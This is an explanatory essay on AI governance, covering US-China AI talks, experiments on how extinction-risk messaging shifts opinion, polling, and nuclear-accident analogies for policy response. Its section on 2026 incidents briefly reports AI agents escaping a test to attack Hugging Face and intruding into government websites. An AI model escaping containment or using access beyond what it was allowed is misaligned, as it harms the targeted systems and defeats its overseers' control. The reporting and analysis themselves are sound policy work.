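Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged them to buy time for human control of AI to catch up with its capabilities. According to China's Ministry of Commerce, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks from 20 to 23 September. The two countries agreed to the more modest steps of meeting again by the end of November and setting up a channel for communicating about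 AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

An incident channel doesn't require either country to give up any AI capability, so neither has much reason to cheat, though a government might still conceal an embarrassing accident. The larger difficulties are practical. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably employ technical staff to share them. Chan expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

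Calls between governments also help only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that present relations allow. He observes that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

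Bessent said on 10 November that the next talks would cover ways to test advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Six days later the United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen later that week.

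Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Verification would be very hard, because no inspector can see whether an officer will think before approving a target chosen by a computer. Even so, both countries may want to keep the promise, because neither gains from a war that its own software starts by mistake.

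The governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Chinese experts have shown more interest in safety rules than in slowing down. At a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's November essay, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish-language article *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation and suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Triolo thinks both countries need such reports at home before their incident channel can work.

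## Whether alarming comparisons and accidents change opinion and policy

A government will slow AI down, whether or not China does the same, only if enough of its own voters and officials want it to. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons or climate change hope to win them over. Some critics fear that talk of extinction is so persuasive that it makes people forget the biased software, fake images and job losses they already face. Researchers have tested that fear fairly thoroughly, but they have hardly tested the effect of the comparisons themselves.

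### Experiments with alarming messages

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

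The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. However, Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, all the groups, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

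Five headlines are limited exposure, however, and extinction stories could distract institutions as well as individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding does not settle how such stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature with time for one AI bill a year could neglect biased software even if every voter cared about both bias and extinction risk.

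The closest thing to a test of arms-race language is an older experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. All participants first read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group then read a security official's argument for staying ahead, another a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third a similar warning from Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to the good of all people. Only Musk's warning made much difference. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27 percent lower among those who read it. Hawking's warning had little effect, so the messenger or the wording may have mattered more than the danger. Because the control group also read about an arms race, the experiment cannot show the effect of that phrase alone.

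Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tells one random group that AI is like nuclear weapons and another that it is like climate change, then asks both what governments should do. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating AI among 2,142 Americans, but the news was about AI's effects on the environment, not about whether AI and climate change are similar dangers. Research on metaphors in general is also less settled than the experiment describing crime as a "beast" or a "virus" suggests. In 2014, Gerard Steen and colleagues published four follow-up experiments that found no effect of the metaphor.

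*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, offers some indirect evidence. When a question compared government review of AI with the review of new drugs, 68 percent chose review over a light-touch approach. When a question offered required or voluntary review, 65 percent chose required review. The questions differed in other ways and the institute campaigns for regulation, but these results do not suggest that the comparison with medicines raised support much.

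Hearing a full argument may change people's views more than reading a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend and answered while the arguments were fresh, so the rise is weak evidence of how the wider public would respond or how long such a change lasts.

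Alarm may also affect what people want from governments more than what they do themselves. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, telling parents that AI tools erode children's quantitative skills shifted their beliefs substantially, by 0.43 standard deviations. The information didn't change demand for the tools, but it increased support for restrictions on everyone. These responses are consistent if parents dislike the technology but don't want their own child to be the only one without it. An AI company that would slow down if its rivals did is in a similar position.

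### What the 64 percent agree on

In a poll by the Associated Press and the NORC research centre, taken from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said it was too fast.

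The majority for slowing AI predates both the summer's incidents and the chief executives' comparisons of AI with weapons and aircraft. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that opinion has softened. They also don't rule out an effect from the extinction statement, which appeared two months before the 2023 poll.

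People also have very different reasons for wanting AI to slow down. In the 2026 poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. When he discussed loss of control, he compared it to *Terminator*. Other people object to data centres. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49 percent opposed new ones in their area, and Gradient Flow's *Why Data Centers Became the Face of the AI Backlash* describes neighbours who hear humming and rattling all day. Someone could be among the 64 percent for any of these reasons without having heard AI compared with a reactor or a virus.

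A single poll question reveals little about how views of AI differ by age. In the September poll, 70 percent of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 percent of those aged 60 and over. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 73 percent of people 65 and over felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Young people can enjoy using AI and still fear for their first jobs, which is a simpler explanation for the difference than the July incidents that came between the two polls.

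The comparison with an arms race seems to have persuaded the public least. Slightly fewer than half of respondents in the September poll thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead. American policy has nevertheless followed the arms-race comparison. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, offers an explanation in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, only a few hundred officials need to find the comparison convincing, and opinion polls do not measure their views.

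Politicians also have little reason to fear that ignoring AI will lose them votes to an opponent, because voters don't clearly prefer either party on the issue. Pointer reports that 23 percent trust the Democrats to handle AI better, 21 percent trust the Republicans and 39 percent trust neither.

### What followed Hiroshima

Some advocates of restraint expect a focusing event to turn this broad but weak support into law. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* argues that major policy changes happen when people feel a problem strongly enough to accept the sacrifices needed to solve it. But big shocks do not always have the expected effect. *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2022) compared American surveys from 2018 and 2020 and found that the pandemic had not raised support for most of the technologies surveyed, although it gave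 people a new reason to avoid human contact.

The bombing of Hiroshima changed American law within a year. In August 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission and made information about the bomb secret. Soviet spies had already taken much of that information, but the law kept it from Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Britain had to develop its own, which it tested in 1952. The American stockpile grew from nine weapons in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

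International limits took much longer, and they followed newer scares. Eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and in August 1963 they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, serious talks on stopping the spread of the bomb began in 1965, when the superpowers expected a wave of new nuclear states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

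Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* credits fear of nuclear catastrophe with mobilising public support for arms control. The test ban is a good example, since parents had learned that fallout was reaching their children's milk. But the ban allowed underground tests, and most nuclear tests in history took place after it. It removed the fallout that people could measure but did much less to limit the arms race.

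### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, though people often blame the accident for ending reactor construction. Orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978. The accident did change public opinion. In CBS News polls, support for building more nuclear plants dropped from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in April 1979.

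The rules that followed targeted the accident's main causes. A presidential commission reported within seven months that the main failings were in how people ran the plant. Operators had misunderstood a stuck valve and cut back the emergency cooling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withheld new operating licences until 1980 and required better training, clearer control rooms and evacuation plans. In December 1979 the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the 2000s.

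Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A valve stuck open there too, and the operators made the same mistake, but they noticed in time and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

A near miss also preceded the Chernobyl accident. In 1983 engineers starting up a reactor of the same type in Lithuania found that lowering the control rods could briefly increase its power. The designers told other plants about the flaw but did not correct it before April 1986, when it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. Afterwards Soviet engineers modified the rods and the fuel. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the accident for two days, until a Swedish plant detected the radiation. Within five months governments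 adopted a convention that requires countries to report such accidents promptly, but they did not adopt a broader convention on reactor safety until 1994.

The reporting convention and the new rods dealt with real causes of the disaster, unlike Italy's response. After a referendum in 1987, Italy closed its remaining reactors by 1990, although none was of the Soviet type, and so took on the harm to health that came from replacing nuclear power. Ukraine kept the last of Chernobyl's reactors running until December 2000.

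### The response to the incidents of 2026

The response to the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, began about as quickly as the response to either nuclear accident. OpenAI paused some of its training, cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model and, as Pointer reports, postponed its initial public offering. The leading companies signed their accord with the White House on safety standards eleven weeks after the attack. Other agents' intrusions into government websites were still coming to light in the week that Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents.

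Very little of this is compulsory, since the accord is voluntary and a company can end a pause whenever it likes. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack in September, but the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. California and New York passed their frontier AI laws in 2025, so those were not responses to it either, though California's already required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Pointer wrote in October that none of the bills in Congress was likely to advance soon, with members away before the midterm elections.

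The *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval reprinted doubts that such remote incidents, without large-scale harm, can sustain political pressure. The two near misses at reactors support that view. So does Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls*, which considers the political salience of near misses exceedingly low. The most direct evidence comes from focus groups that a research firm held in July and August, in which most participants had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

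Many participants were horrified once they heard about the attack. In the July sessions, the firm had cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August it told the story of the attack instead, and it reports that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering. There was no control group, and the firm had also rewritten other parts of its script, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the story. Participants had already supported the proposed safety rules in July, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Still, the main problem may be that few people hear about an incident without victims, rather than that such an incident cannot move them.

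Three Mile Island does not fit the *Foreign Affairs* argument well. The accident killed nobody at the time and released little radiation, but it led to years of stricter rules. However, it was not remote, since about 144,000 people left their homes. The United States also already had a regulator that could impose new requirements on every reactor without waiting for Congress, and rules can change much faster after an accident when an agency has that power. No American agency licenses frontier models.

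An incident that hurts nobody can also lead to a new institution if the institution is cheap and threatens nobody's business. In November 1988 a graduate student accidentally released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* recounts that the worm halted about a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours, and that the Pentagon's research agency responded by setting up the first computer emergency response team. A national office that collected reports of AI incidents would be a similar step. Requiring companies to wait before using their best models for research would cost them far more and give them more reason to fight it.

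*Warning shots a theory* argues that governments may act without a disaster, because concern has grown very quickly since the start of 2026 and job losses could create the will to stop AI. That is plausible, but politicians who respond to anger over jobs and electricity bills will probably write laws about those issues. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 57 percent of voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them without AI-specific rules. A local ban might move a data centre to the next county, where a company could run the same poorly isolated test.
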